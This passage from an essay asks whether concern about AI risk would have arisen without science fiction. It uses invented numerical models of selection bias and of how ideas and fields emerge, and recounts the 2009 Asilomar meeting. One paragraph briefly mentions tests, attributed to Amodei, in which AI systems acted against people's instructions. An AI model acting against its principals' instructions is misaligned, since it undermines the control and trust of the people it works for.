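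Millions of people must belong in the empty cell, for non-readers who aren't worried about AI. They are missing because journalists don't ask people with no interest in AI risk whether they read science fiction. An invented example shows how much this selection can distort the public record. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 researchers read science fiction, and that exactly 10% of readers and 10% of non-readers worry about AI. Suppose also that 20% of worried readers, 4% of worried non-readers, 1% of unworried readers and no unworried non-readers have made both facts public. The public record would then contain 15 worried readers, one worried non-reader, about seven unworried readers and no unworried non-readers. Those proportions are close to the real grid's, even though reading has no connection with worry in the example.

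### Whether, when and among whom

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that if we could restart history, the industrial revolution might come at a different time or place, but after long enough we would expect much the same inventions. The same reasoning applies to an idea that people can work out from the machines in front of them, so it is much easier to predict that the idea will arise than to predict when.

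A simple model makes the difference visible. Its figures are invented. Suppose that on average one person every five years works out the argument and takes it seriously, and that four out of five of them would not have done so without science fiction. Remove the fiction, and one such person appears every 25 years. The chance that nobody at all would have appeared in the 75 years since Turing's talk is

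e^(−75/25) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

The concern would very probably have arisen without fiction, even if most of the people who had it needed fiction to develop it. The average wait for the first person to develop it would have been 25 years instead of five.

A field is more fragile than an idea, because it needs several people who are concerned about the problem at the same time and can find one another. Suppose it needs at least three new people within a decade. Cutting the rate at which such people appear to a fifth of the original lowers the chance of that in any given decade from about 32% to 0.8%, a factor of about forty. The model treats these people as independent, which they were not, since Yudkowsky recruited Tallinn. But accounting for recruitment would probably widen the gap, because recruitment also needs someone to start it. If fiction was ever close to necessary, it was for bringing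 enough people together around 2000, and much less for producing the idea.

The behaviour of AI researchers fits this, since they had had Good's argument for more than forty years and it took pressure from outsiders to get a meeting. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of their main professional association, held one at Asilomar in California, partly about the long-term dangers. He had been a friend of Good's, and told Khatchadourian that he had noticed people outside the field studying Good's paper like a Bible. He thought it would be useful to find out whether the argument had merit. Most participants were sceptical. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the long-term panel, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In their conclusions, the participants hinted that transhumanists had created much of the sense of urgency.

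Without those outsiders, the researchers would presumably have kept ignoring the question until the behavior of their own systems forced them to consider it. The concern would then have arisen sometime in the past few years, when tests such as the ones Amodei describes began to show AI systems acting against people's instructions. It would have started among engineers and security specialists, who might have discussed faults and safeguards and said little about the fate of the galaxy. Even this is uncertain, because people who already had the concern designed many of those tests.

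It also assumes that AI would have been developed just as soon without fiction. Farrell raises the possibility that it would not. He recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the hard work and saving that launched modern capitalism, and wonders whether visions of superhuman AI similarly attracted money and effort to projects that would otherwise have seemed too speculative. He goes no further than "perhaps not". But Hassabis read Banks while he was designing computer games, long before DeepMind. If novels sped up the development of AI as well as the worry about it, then without science fiction both might have come later, with about the same number of years between them.
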